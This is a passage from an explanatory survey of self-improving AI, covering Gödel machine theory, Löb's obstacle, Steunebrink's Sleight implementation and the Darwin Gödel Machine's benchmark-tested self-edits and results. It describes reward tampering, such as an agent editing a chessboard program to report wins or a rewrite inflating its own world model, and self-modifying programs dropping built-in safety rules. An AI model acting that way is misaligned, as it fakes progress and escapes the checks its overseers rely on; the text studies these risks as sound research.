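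Everitt and colleagues say that their result does not cover this. The chess agent will not edit its utility function, but it might edit the program that runs the chessboard to make it report wins. They see some advantage in utility functions that depend on more than a reward signal, for example on the agent's own actions, because a designer can then write the goal so that faking the signal does not raise the agent's utility. Hibbard's utility functions have a similar purpose. The designer still has to formally define a clean room, and the Gödel machine's proof cannot show whether the definition is right.

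### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Even with true axioms and a well-chosen goal, a Gödel machine cannot make some useful rewrites, because it cannot prove that they are useful. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. One of these is the statement that the system is consistent.

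A hypothetical environment shows how this could affect a rewrite. A left lever gives 1 unit of reward per cycle and a right lever gives 2. A device on the right lever checks one proof in $\mathcal{A}$ per cycle and permanently ends all rewards if it finds a contradiction. If $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent, the right lever is always better. But to prove this for a life of any length, the machine would have to prove in $\mathcal{A}$ that $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent, which is impossible if $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent. For a fixed number of cycles, the machine could check the same proofs as the device, but this would use up much of the time in which it could have received the larger reward.

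Schmidhuber also discusses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none does. For example, no program can tell for every program whether it outputs 0 on every input. On the most extreme reading of the theorem, a Gödel machine could prove only trivial improvements. Schmidhuber replies that this sense of "trivial" has little to do with what scientists mean by the word. The theorem also concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

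Another reason Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle than it may appear is that it only rules out a method that works for every program. A Gödel machine needs a proof for only one candidate at a time, and its searcher writes the candidates. Some programs' behavior is easy to prove. For example, a program that consists of "output 0" clearly outputs 0 on every input.

The second result is Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. No machine could therefore guarantee a solution that is optimal among all programs. The practical effect may be small, since the exceptions can include every input the machine will ever receive.

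Schmidhuber replies to all three results that a Gödel machine ignores an improvement it cannot prove useful, and that humans could not do much either if no proof exists. The first part is correct, so incompleteness can make the machine miss improvements but does not make it accept harmful changes. The second part is less convincing, because people often adopt changes without proof. Programmers keep a faster version of a program after testing it, and mathematicians rely on the consistency of systems that cannot prove their own consistency.

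Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, distinguishes using a guarantee from finding one. The paper examines when an agent that learns a yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher can safely stop asking. In one example, the rule depends on the last three binary digits of a number. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit the correct rule, which outputs 1 if the sum of the last two digits is odd and 0 otherwise. They also fit the rule "output the third digit from the end", which gives the wrong answer for 1. If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, only the correct rule of this kind fits the answers.

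The agent can know this because the designer told it what form the rule takes. Lu proves that no program can take arbitrary rules, written as programs, and always produce a set of questions that separates them. This is impossible even for two rules, because they may be the same rule written differently, and a search for a difference would then never end. Using a correct set of questions is easy once it is supplied. A Gödel machine's designer can help in the same way by adding true and useful axioms. Lu stresses that the result sets no upper limit on improvement in practice.

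### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when a machine that relies on proofs wants to build a version of itself that also relies on proofs. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement $P$, let $\Box P$ stand for "$\mathcal{A}$ proves $P$". If $\mathcal{A}$ is sound, then whatever it proves is true, so $\Box P \rightarrow P$ (if $\mathcal{A}$ proves $P$, then $P$) holds for every $P$. One might expect $\mathcal{A}$ to be able to prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can already prove:

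$$\text{if } \mathcal{A} \text{ proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \mathcal{A} \text{ proves } P$$

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let $L$ be the sentence "if $\mathcal{A}$ proves $L$, then $P$". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in any system with enough arithmetic. Now suppose that $\mathcal{A}$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. It can then reason as follows:

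1. Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ proves $L$. Checking a proof is mechanical, so $\mathcal{A}$ also proves that it proves $L$. These two results together give $P$, so $\mathcal{A}$ proves $P$.
2. By the assumption $\Box P \rightarrow P$, it follows that $P$ is true. So if $\mathcal{A}$ proves $L$, then $P$.
3. That is exactly what $L$ states, so $\mathcal{A}$ has now proved $L$.
4. $\mathcal{A}$ can check this proof and so prove that it proves $L$. Together with $L$, this gives $P$.

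If $P$ is the statement "0 = 1", then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that $\mathcal{A}$ never proves 0 = 1, in other words, that $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about itself also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose a Gödel machine considers replacing itself with a version that has a better proof searcher and still makes a rewrite only after $\mathcal{A}$ has proved it useful. The old version cannot check the new version's later rewrites one by one, because finding them is the new version's job. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, argue that an agent's reasoning about its future versions has to be reliable even when those versions are far more intelligent than it is. The old version therefore needs a general argument, and the obvious one is:

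1. The new version makes a rewrite only if $\mathcal{A}$ proves that the rewrite is useful.
2. If $\mathcal{A}$ proves that a rewrite is useful, then it is useful.
3. So every rewrite that the new version makes will be useful.

The second step is $\Box P \rightarrow P$, where $P$ is "this rewrite is useful". By Löb's theorem, $\mathcal{A}$ can prove this step only for rewrites that it can already prove useful. If $\mathcal{A}$ could prove it for every rewrite, it could also prove that every rewrite is useful, including one that erases the whole program.

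Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalize such an agent runs into the obstacle.

A formal system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let $\mathcal{A}_0$ be a basic system, and let each $\mathcal{A}_{n+1}$ be $\mathcal{A}_n$ with added axioms stating that whatever $\mathcal{A}_n$ proves is true. A machine that uses $\mathcal{A}_5$ can approve a successor that uses $\mathcal{A}_4$, which can approve one that uses $\mathcal{A}_3$, but each successor can prove less than the one before. After five rewrites, the machine is left with $\mathcal{A}_0$ and cannot approve another successor in this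 way.

Fallenstein and Soares apply the obstacle to Gödel machines in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). They consider a machine that is about to rewrite itself into a second machine with the same proof searcher. The first machine looks for a proof that a third machine, with a very slightly different searcher, would do at least as well as the second. The third machine will also make only rewrites that it has proved useful, but this helps the proof only if the first machine can show that what the third one proves is true.

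The obstacle affects even Schmidhuber's example of an easy rewrite, which doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Suppose the faster searcher finds the same rewrites in half the time. This is an advantage only if the rewrites are good, because a bad rewrite does more damage the sooner it is made. To prove that the faster searcher is better, the machine therefore has to show that the rewrites it finds will be good, and the natural argument is that $\mathcal{A}$ will have proved them useful.

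Some rewrites do not depend on this argument. The rewrite that holds down a lever and deletes the proof searcher does not require the machine to trust a successor's proofs, because no successor will produce any. A machine might also be able to limit the harm that later rewrites could do, or prove in advance that a few particular ones are useful. The argument most affects the rewrites that make the design interesting, those that keep a general proof searcher and leave it free to find things the old version did not foresee.

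Schmidhuber published his paper a decade before this argument and does not discuss Löb's theorem in it. He requires the proof of a first change to cover all later ones, and Löb's theorem is a reason to doubt that the machine can find such a proof. His general reply about unprovable improvements still applies, because the machine keeps its present software if it cannot prove that a successor is trustworthy. The obstacle therefore makes the machine less useful without making it less safe.

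### Partial remedies

A designer could start a machine with a limited life high in the series of systems. If the machine can make at most a billion rewrites, it can begin with $\mathcal{A}_{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ and move down one level each time without running out of levels. Each successor would be only slightly weaker than the last. But the designer would have to accept all the added axioms as true from the start, and the machine could never use this argument to approve a successor as strong as itself.

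The opposite approach is to let an agent fully trust successors that use the same system, but careless versions of this lead to false conclusions. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that can put off an important task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the task is to press a button at some point, no matter which day. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will act only if it has proved that the button will eventually be pressed, so it concludes that it can safely leave the task until tomorrow. Every later version reasons the same way, and none ever presses the button.

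Without such trust, simple approaches do not let the agent justify "even obviously safe rewrites", according to a summary of Fallenstein and Soares's findings by MIRI, the research institute where they worked. A remedy must therefore allow enough trust for useful rewrites without allowing the false conclusion about the button.

Soares reports in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014) that he and Fallenstein had shown how certain agents that rely on proofs can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. He extends the result to environments described by causal graphs (diagrams of which events influence which others) that have a particular structure. These results show that the obstacle can be overcome in some environments, but not that a Gödel machine could prove the necessary facts about an ordinary, messy one.

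Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent might consider it 99.9 per cent likely that its successor's conclusions are true, without proving that they are. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole plan for responding to what it might observe.

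Schmidhuber's standard design already uses probabilities, but only inside the statements it proves. The machine may assign a probability to rain, but it still needs an ordinary proof that a rewrite has higher expected utility. Adding probabilities for the environment therefore does not avoid Löb's theorem. To use Armstrong's idea, a designer would have to change the acceptance rule so that the machine could make a rewrite that is very probably useful without proving that it is useful.

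## Attempts to build a Gödel machine

In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed yet, and that one would probably require a careful choice of initial axioms and proof searcher. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, then tried to build one. By 2011 the two had built a virtual machine, a program that acts as a computer for other programs, on which a first Gödel machine could run. They explain the design in "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012).

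Most modern programming languages hide the internals of a running program, because people make mistakes when they write code that changes itself. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber thought self-modifying code was worth reconsidering because automated reasoning was maturing, and a machine might be able to work out the consequences of a change better than a programmer could.

### How a running program inspects itself

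A program in the middle of a run is more than its source code. It also has the present values of its variables and a list of what remains to be done, which computer scientists call its continuation. For example, the continuation might be

```
{ A(); if B() then C() else D() }
```

A self-reflective language has to let a program read and change its variables and its continuation at any moment. The continuation is the steps the program has yet to run. For example, the program may be about to run `A` and then `B`, followed by either `C` or `D` depending on the result of `B`. The language must also give the program access to the interpreter, the software that carries out the program's instructions.

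But another interpreter may be running that interpreter, and so on. In the 1980s researchers pictured this as an infinite tower, with a program on each floor running the one below. Steunebrink objected that the rules of such a machine would have no foundation, since there would always be another floor to inspect. He describes an alternative, Sleight, in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight, which he called a "reflective bungalow", has only one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. The interpreter moves up a floor by taking a saved state off the stack and continuing from it, and moves down by putting its present state on the stack.

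Sleight translates programs from Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and runs them in very small blocks. A program can interrupt itself or another program between any two blocks. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this allowed about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second. The inspected program normally stops during the inspection, but it can also keep running, in which case a program that inspects itself changes its own state by doing so. Steunebrink says a program can easily cripple itself in Sleight but cannot crash the virtual machine, which is therefore the fixed part of the system.

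### What ran and what did not

In October 2013 Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the technical problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time "can be considered solved", but that the Gödel machine itself was still "ongoing work". He was trying to describe Sleight's operational semantics, the rules by which each instruction changes the machine's state, inside a program that Sleight was running. A proof searcher needs these rules to derive what a candidate rewrite will do. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that had limited resources and contained the prover.

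Steunebrink had therefore built a way to make rewrites but no working way to prove them useful, and the interview contains no mention of a proved rewrite. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, write that practical systems have since replaced Schmidhuber's guarantees with statistical approximations. They add that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. It seems that no Gödel machine has yet proved and carried out a non-trivial rewrite of itself, at least in public.

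Steunebrink himself was "not too optimistic" that anyone could program such a machine, start it and wait. He was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program, and he expected that people would have to test and correct such systems as they grew, much as schools test children.

### Finding the proof

The 2012 chapter states the target theorem as a comparison of two continuations:

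$$u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ switchprog\}\big) > u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{scheduler\}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the machine's expected state shortly before time $t$, and $\bar{s}$ is its present state, which supplies the utility function $u$. The scheduler alternates between the problem solver and the proof searcher, so running it means continuing as before.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to look for a proof. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms and check whether any is the target theorem, as in Schmidhuber's original design. Or it can start with a candidate change, such as an optimization that a good compiler would make, and copy its own state into a sandbox. It then runs both continuations, with and without the change, until it can show which has the higher utility or time $t$ arrives. The sandbox makes it safe to try the candidate but cannot replace the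 proof, because running both continuations to the end would take about as long as the rest of the machine's life. The machine therefore has to compare them by reasoning from a short run.

Suppose the problem solver calculates the same value 1,000 times in a loop, and the candidate rewrite calculates it once before the loop. It is easy to prove that both versions give the same results and that the new one takes fewer steps. But the target theorem also requires proving that the machine would not do better by leaving the loop alone and searching for something else. With the original searcher, even a fairly short proof technique can take longer than the age of the universe to find.

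This obstacle has become smaller now that some language models write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved four of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems this way.

A Gödel machine could use such a model to propose proof techniques. The model would not have to be reliable, because a technique can add only valid lines to a proof. With the original probabilities, a technique of 40 instructions slows the search by a factor of about $10^{48}$. If a language model proposed that technique once in a million attempts, the factor would fall to about $10^6$.

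However, the target theorem is about the whole machine, which would now include a neural network with billions of weights, whereas an olympiad problem is a short statement about numbers or shapes. The theorem's right-hand side also depends on what that network would find if the search went on, and it is very hard to prove anything about that. Sometimes the machine can avoid having to do so by proving a limit on what any later rewrite could earn, as in the lever example. If the rewrite leaves a general proof searcher in place, the machine also has to deal with Löb's theorem. AI provers therefore help most with smaller steps, such as showing that a faster subroutine gives the same results.

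### Writing axioms for the hardware and the world

A better prover still has to start from the axioms it receives. In slightly simplified form, Schmidhuber's hardware axiom about the address of the current instruction is

$$\big(0 < n < 2^{64}-1,\ \ s_{1:64}(t) = n,\ \ s_{65}(t) = 0\big) \;\rightarrow\; s_{1:64}(t+1) = n+1$$

The first 64 bits of the state hold the address $n$, bit 65 is 0 unless a jump is due, and the condition on $n$ excludes an overflow. Schmidhuber is right that such axioms can describe any abstract model of hardware. A real processor also has interrupts, several cores that share memory, and occasional errors that flip a bit. The axiom above is false for any cycle in which one of these changes the address.

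Sleight makes the job easier, because the axioms can describe the virtual machine, whose rules Steunebrink calls "extremely simple". These axioms hold only as long as the real computer runs the virtual machine correctly. Timing is also a problem, because the 2012 design measures time steps in elementary instructions, not in clock ticks. If the operating system pauses the virtual machine for a second, no instructions run, but a robot that the virtual machine controls keeps moving. The designer therefore needs another axiom about how long an instruction can take, and it would be hard to find one that is both true and useful on an ordinary desktop computer.

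The environment is harder to describe than the hardware. Schmidhuber lists several possible assumptions about it. A weak one is that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs. Another uses the Speed Prior, which gives a low probability to environments that take a lot of computation to produce. A much stronger one is that the current input always identifies the state of the environment.

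The strong assumption makes proofs much easier, but it fails in ordinary settings. For example, a warehouse robot's camera might show the same picture in aisle 3 and aisle 7, although there is a charger around the corner from aisle 3 and a staircase around the corner from aisle 7. If the axioms treat the two aisles as the same state, the robot can prove that turning the corner in aisle 7 will take it to the charger. Lean would accept that proof, since every step follows from the axioms. The robot can find out that the aisles differ only through observation, not by getting better at proving theorems.

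### Adding up rewards to the end of the machine's life

The utility function also has to predict what the rewrite will earn for the rest of the machine's life. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber calculate this one instruction at a time. If the next instruction can have only one result, which changes the state $s$ to $s'$ and the continuation $c$ to $c'$, the formula is

$$u_{\bar{s}}(s, c) = E_{\mu_s, M_s}\big[r_{\bar{s}}(s, \cdot)\big] + u_{\bar{s}}(s', c')$$

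The first term is the expected reward in state $s$. $M_s$ is the set of environments that the machine treats as possible in that state, and $\mu_s$ gives their probabilities. The second term applies the same formula to everything that follows, until no instructions are left. When an instruction can have several results, the machine averages over them.

The number of possible futures grows very fast. Suppose a delivery robot does one thing if a customer is at home and another if not. There are about a million possible histories after 20 deliveries and more than $10^{90}$ after 300. A proof can sometimes cover all of them at once, for example by showing that a new route planner never takes longer than the old one. But most worthwhile changes help in some cases and hurt in others. If the new planner saves four minutes on most days but loses an hour when a certain bridge is closed, the proof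 needs the probability of a closure for every year that the robot will work.

The formula is also hard to get right. The reward function comes from the present state $\bar{s}$, which keeps a rewrite from looking better by changing what counts as reward. But the model of the environment comes from $s$, the state under evaluation, because the machine should use whatever it will have learned by then. Read literally, the formula therefore lets a rewrite look better by changing the model. Suppose the robot earns one unit of reward for each customer it finds at home, and its model puts the chance of that at 60 per cent. A rewrite could change this figure to 100 per cent. The formula would use the new figure for all later deliveries, so the rewrite would appear to raise the robot's reward by two thirds even if the robot delivered no more parcels than before.

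Schmidhuber's original formula avoids this by using the same probabilities $\mu$ throughout. A designer could also allow only observations to change the model. A stronger theorem prover would not correct the formula, and might well find the harmful rewrite sooner.

### What formal work on self-modification proves

A proof about a self-modifying program can establish several properties. Correctness means that the program meets a specification, such as "the output is the input in alphabetical order". Safety means that it never does something forbidden, such as driving a robot above a certain speed. Improvement means that the new version has higher utility than the old one. A rewritten sorting program can be correct and safe but slower than the version it replaced, so proofs of correctness and safety would not be enough for a Gödel machine to adopt it.

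Steunebrink's later work deals more directly with safety. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outline Holon, a system that uses methods from category theory, the mathematical study of structures and the relations between them, to reason about a whole from the properties of its parts. They require such a system to be able to determine whether a change can preserve a desired property. This is a more modest aim than Schmidhuber's and probably a more practical one, because the machine doesn't have to predict its earnings for the next ten years to show that a new route planner keeps the robot below its speed limit.

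Zhang and colleagues do deal with improvement, and claim that a certain kind of program is equivalent to the Gödel machine. Their "introspective self-improvement program" reads its own source code $e$, simulates itself for at most $T$ steps, judges the record of the simulation and writes a new version $e'$:

$$e' = M\big(V(f_T(e))\big)$$

Here $f_T$ is the simulator, $V$ is the evaluator and $M$ is the part that modifies the code. The equivalence depends on the choice of $V$ and $M$. Zhang and colleagues replace $V$ with a check that accepts a change only if the record contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and they replace $M$ with his proof searcher. They then point out that the two systems' acceptance conditions are "definitionally equal".

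This validly shows that one can write a Gödel machine as an introspective program. It guarantees nothing about a language model that reviews its own code, because such a model has neither the proof check nor the axioms. The designer still has to supply the axioms and the utility function. The paper assumes that the axioms are consistent, but as with the original theorem, they also have to be true. The equivalence therefore removes none of the three practical obstacles.

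Their definition of equivalence also ignores speed. It requires only that both systems start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and respond in the same way to the same inputs. A program that simulates itself usually needs several instructions for each one that it simulates. Suppose a Gödel machine needs five minutes to prove that an agent should leave for a shop that closes in half an hour. An equivalent program that takes ten times as long would find the same proof after 50 minutes, when the shop has closed. The claim that Schmidhuber's optimality carries over therefore seems to hold only if the environment does not change while the program computes.

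Zhang and colleagues also argue that such a program can rewrite itself into any source code, so no safety rule written into the code is certain to survive. Their proof uses an $M$ that goes through every possible text and a $V$ that accepts everything. But by their definition, a program's next version depends on the $V$ and $M$ it already contains. If $M$ always returns the code unchanged, the program can never change. The proof therefore shows what is reachable when someone is free to choose $V$ and $M$. A given program may be unable to reach a version without its safety rule.

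They recommend enforcing safety rules from outside the program, in code it cannot change, much as Lenat did with EURISKO's protected code. That advice is still sound for any program that can edit its own evaluator.

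## The Darwin Gödel Machine: benchmark tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) changes its own code and tests the result on programming tasks, without first proving that the change is beneficial. It rewrites its agent code, which is the prompts, tools and control program around a foundation model (a large pretrained model, such as a language model). Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) dropped Schmidhuber's proof requirement because they consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system.

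The Darwin Gödel Machine paper gives the example of a tool for running tests. Its effect on a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the task, even though the tool seems obviously useful, and one that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof that the tool helps would need axioms that predict what the model will do with it. It is much easier to give the agent the tool and count how many tasks it solves.

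The DGM keeps the Gödel machine's self-reference. The agent that solves the tasks also edits its own code, so a change that makes it a better programmer may also help it make the next change. The code is in Python, a general-purpose language, so in principle the agent could turn itself into any program.

The Gödel machine's target theorem covers a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, but the DGM replaces the proof with a benchmark score, which measures only the tasks an agent solves now. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. This is plausible, but an agent could get better at fixing bugs in other people's projects without getting better at finding its own faults.

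The Global Optimality Theorem also ensured that a small improvement would not block a larger one. Tests can't ensure this, so the DGM keeps an archive of earlier agents and can go back to any of them. It is named after Darwin because it produces variants, favours the successful ones and preserves many lines of descent.

### Choosing a parent

A run starts with a single, deliberately simple agent in the archive. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them, and the second tool can only handle whole files. In each iteration the DGM draws a parent from the archive at random, giving each agent the weight

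$$w = \frac{\sigma\big(10(s - 0.5)\big)}{1 + c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score, the share of benchmark tasks it solved, and $c$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An agent's chance of being chosen as the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

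For example, an archive might contain three agents:

| Score $s$ | Children $c$ | $\sigma(10(s-0.5))$ | Weight $w$ | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 17% |

The best agent is not the most likely parent, because it already has four children. If all three had the same number of children, the DGM would choose the first about ten times as often as the third. The weights also change during the run. If the second agent has another working child, its weight falls to 0.090, below the first agent's.

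Any agent with an imperfect score can become a parent, even if its score is very low. Children that can no longer edit code do not count towards $c$, so producing them does not make an agent less likely to be chosen again.

### From a failed task to a new agent

Once it has a parent, the DGM normally picks one of the tasks that the parent failed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes this step in detail. In runs on SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, the program sometimes picks a goal written by its designers instead, such as avoiding attempts that end without changing the code. It does this at least a quarter of the time on average, and more often if the parent has certain known problems.

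If it has picked a failed task, the iteration continues as follows:

1. OpenAI's o1, a separate language model, receives the parent's code, the log of its attempt and the results of the benchmark's hidden tests. It has to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and describe it as a request to a software engineer.
2. The parent receives the request and carries it out on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
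3. The DGM tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it continues to a larger set.
4. If the child runs and can edit code, the DGM adds it to the archive with its score. Otherwise it discards the child.

On SWE-bench, the larger set has 50 more tasks. A child that solves more than 40 per cent of the 60 tasks so far and ranks among the two best agents in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, the other benchmark, a child needs more than 40 per cent on the first 10 tasks to get 50 more. Testing in stages saves money on weak agents and gives strong ones a more precise score.

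The diagnosing model sees the hidden tests, including the code that checks the answer, so it could suggest a change that solves only one task. The instructions forbid this, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorized answers in the logs and the modified code. The diagnosis may even have too little influence on the edit, since an analysis by He found no detectable tendency for edits to repair the failures that prompted them.

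A child agent stays in the archive if it works and can edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent. Its score affects how often it becomes a parent. An edit that lowers the score does little harm because the parent is still in the archive. In the Gödel machine, by contrast, a rewrite changes the only running copy of the software.

### What the agents changed

Some of the edits behind the best SWE-bench agent were ordinary software engineering. One child added a check for attempts that changed nothing or changed only test files. If an attempt failed the check, the agent restored the original files and tried again with a note about what had gone wrong, up to three attempts in total. Another child added an option to view a range of lines instead of a whole file.

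A later child agent replaced the command for overwriting a whole file with one that changes only a given passage of text. The new command works only if the passage occurs exactly once in the file, which keeps the agent from changing the wrong place. Many later agents in the run descended from this one. Several agents tried to add finer editing tools in different ways, and Zhang and colleagues report that such differences could greatly affect the score.

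Other agents began to produce several solutions and have a foundation model choose among them, or to take previous attempts into account. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A program that kept only improvements would have discarded both and never produced their descendants, including the best agent.

### The scores in 2025

SWE-bench tasks come from problems that people reported in open-source software. The agent has to edit a Python project, sometimes across several files, so that hidden tests pass. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks require a solution in a single file.

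For both benchmarks, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a language model from Anthropic, to edit their own code. They also used it to work on the SWE-bench tasks, but used OpenAI's smaller o3-mini for the Polyglot tasks. Each run had 80 iterations, with one new agent per iteration.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. OpenHands, the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 tasks, or two more tasks. Some closed-source agents did better. All 200 tasks come from three Python projects, mostly from Django, so the result covers a narrow range of software.

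The best score on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where the rise was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The second comparison is more informative because the DGM had used the 50 tasks to choose which agents to build on.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with the cheaper model. This is expensive for an experiment, but a research group can do it, unlike the Gödel machine's proof search.

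These scores are weak evidence of what coding agents can do now. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate agent code on current coding benchmarks. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful test of coding ability, after an audit found faulty tests and showed that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026. The 2025 results are still useful for comparing versions of the DGM with one another.

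### Removing the archive or the self-editing

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the system, each with one part changed. In the fixed-editor version, the first agent made every edit, so improvements to the agents never improved the editing. The version without an archive always edited the latest agent that still worked. The greedy version kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent.

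| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive reduced performance the most. The version without it made no progress on Polyglot and gained three points on SWE-bench. When the DGM has only one agent to build on, a bad edit affects every later agent. The greedy version also did worse than the full DGM, which suggests that it helps to keep building on agents other than the current best.

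With the fixed editor, the system improved by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full DGM. More than half of the gain on each benchmark was therefore possible without an editor that benefits from its own edits, which is the feature that makes the system self-improving in the strict sense.

Self-editing also produced more working agents. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of the full DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent of the fixed editor's. Some of the full system's advantage may come from having more working agents to choose from, even if the individual edits were no better.

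The differences are also less certain than they look in the table. A ten-point difference on 50 Polyglot tasks is only five tasks. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result seems repeatable, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for the other versions. The fixed-editor and no-archive runs on SWE-bench also cost only about $10,000 each, so the versions were compared over the same number of iterations but not with the same amount of computing.

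### Other models and languages

An edit might help only with the model or the tasks used to select it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting different foundation models into the first agent and the best one, without further self-modification:

| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
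| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The improvements transferred well on SWE-bench, where the best agent gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the run. On Polyglot the gains almost disappeared when the model was changed. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but the Polyglot increase of just over one point is weak support for this. The changes to the Polyglot agent may mainly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

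Improvements also transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2 per cent. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. Better file viewing and editing probably help with almost any programming task, which may explain why the SWE-bench agent did so well on Polyglot.

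Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the DGM that used only Polyglot's Python tasks. Its best agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent from a run that had used tasks in all the languages. So the edits helped with more than Python, though they may still have been specific to Polyglot's kind of task.

### What the program cannot change

The DGM can edit only the agent code. It cannot retrain the foundation models, choose different benchmark tasks, or change how the archive works, how parents are selected, or how the diagnosis step works, including the instructions to o1. Zhang and colleagues say they left the archive procedure fixed because comparing different procedures would require many complete runs and their computing budget was limited.

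In the DGM, an agent that damages its own ability to edit code fails the first tests and never enters the archive. Agents also cannot rewrite the rule that compares them with other agents, as programs in the earlier question-answering example could. But the DGM has no separate check that an agent still pursues its original goal. If an edit made the code less secure without lowering the benchmark score, later agents could inherit the flaw.

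The fixed diagnosis step limits what the DGM can improve. Its instructions are written for a programming agent, so they are of little use for reviewing a scientific paper. Reviewing may also have little to do with programming skill, so an agent could become an excellent reviewer without getting any better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the program edit the step that decides what to change. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies agents. The second part can rewrite itself, and it starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both this system and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

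| Part | DGM | Hyperagents, main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and workflow for solving tasks | editable | editable |
| How the program decides what to improve | fixed | editable |
| Foundation model | fixed | fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | fixed | fixed |
| Choice of parents | fixed | fixed |

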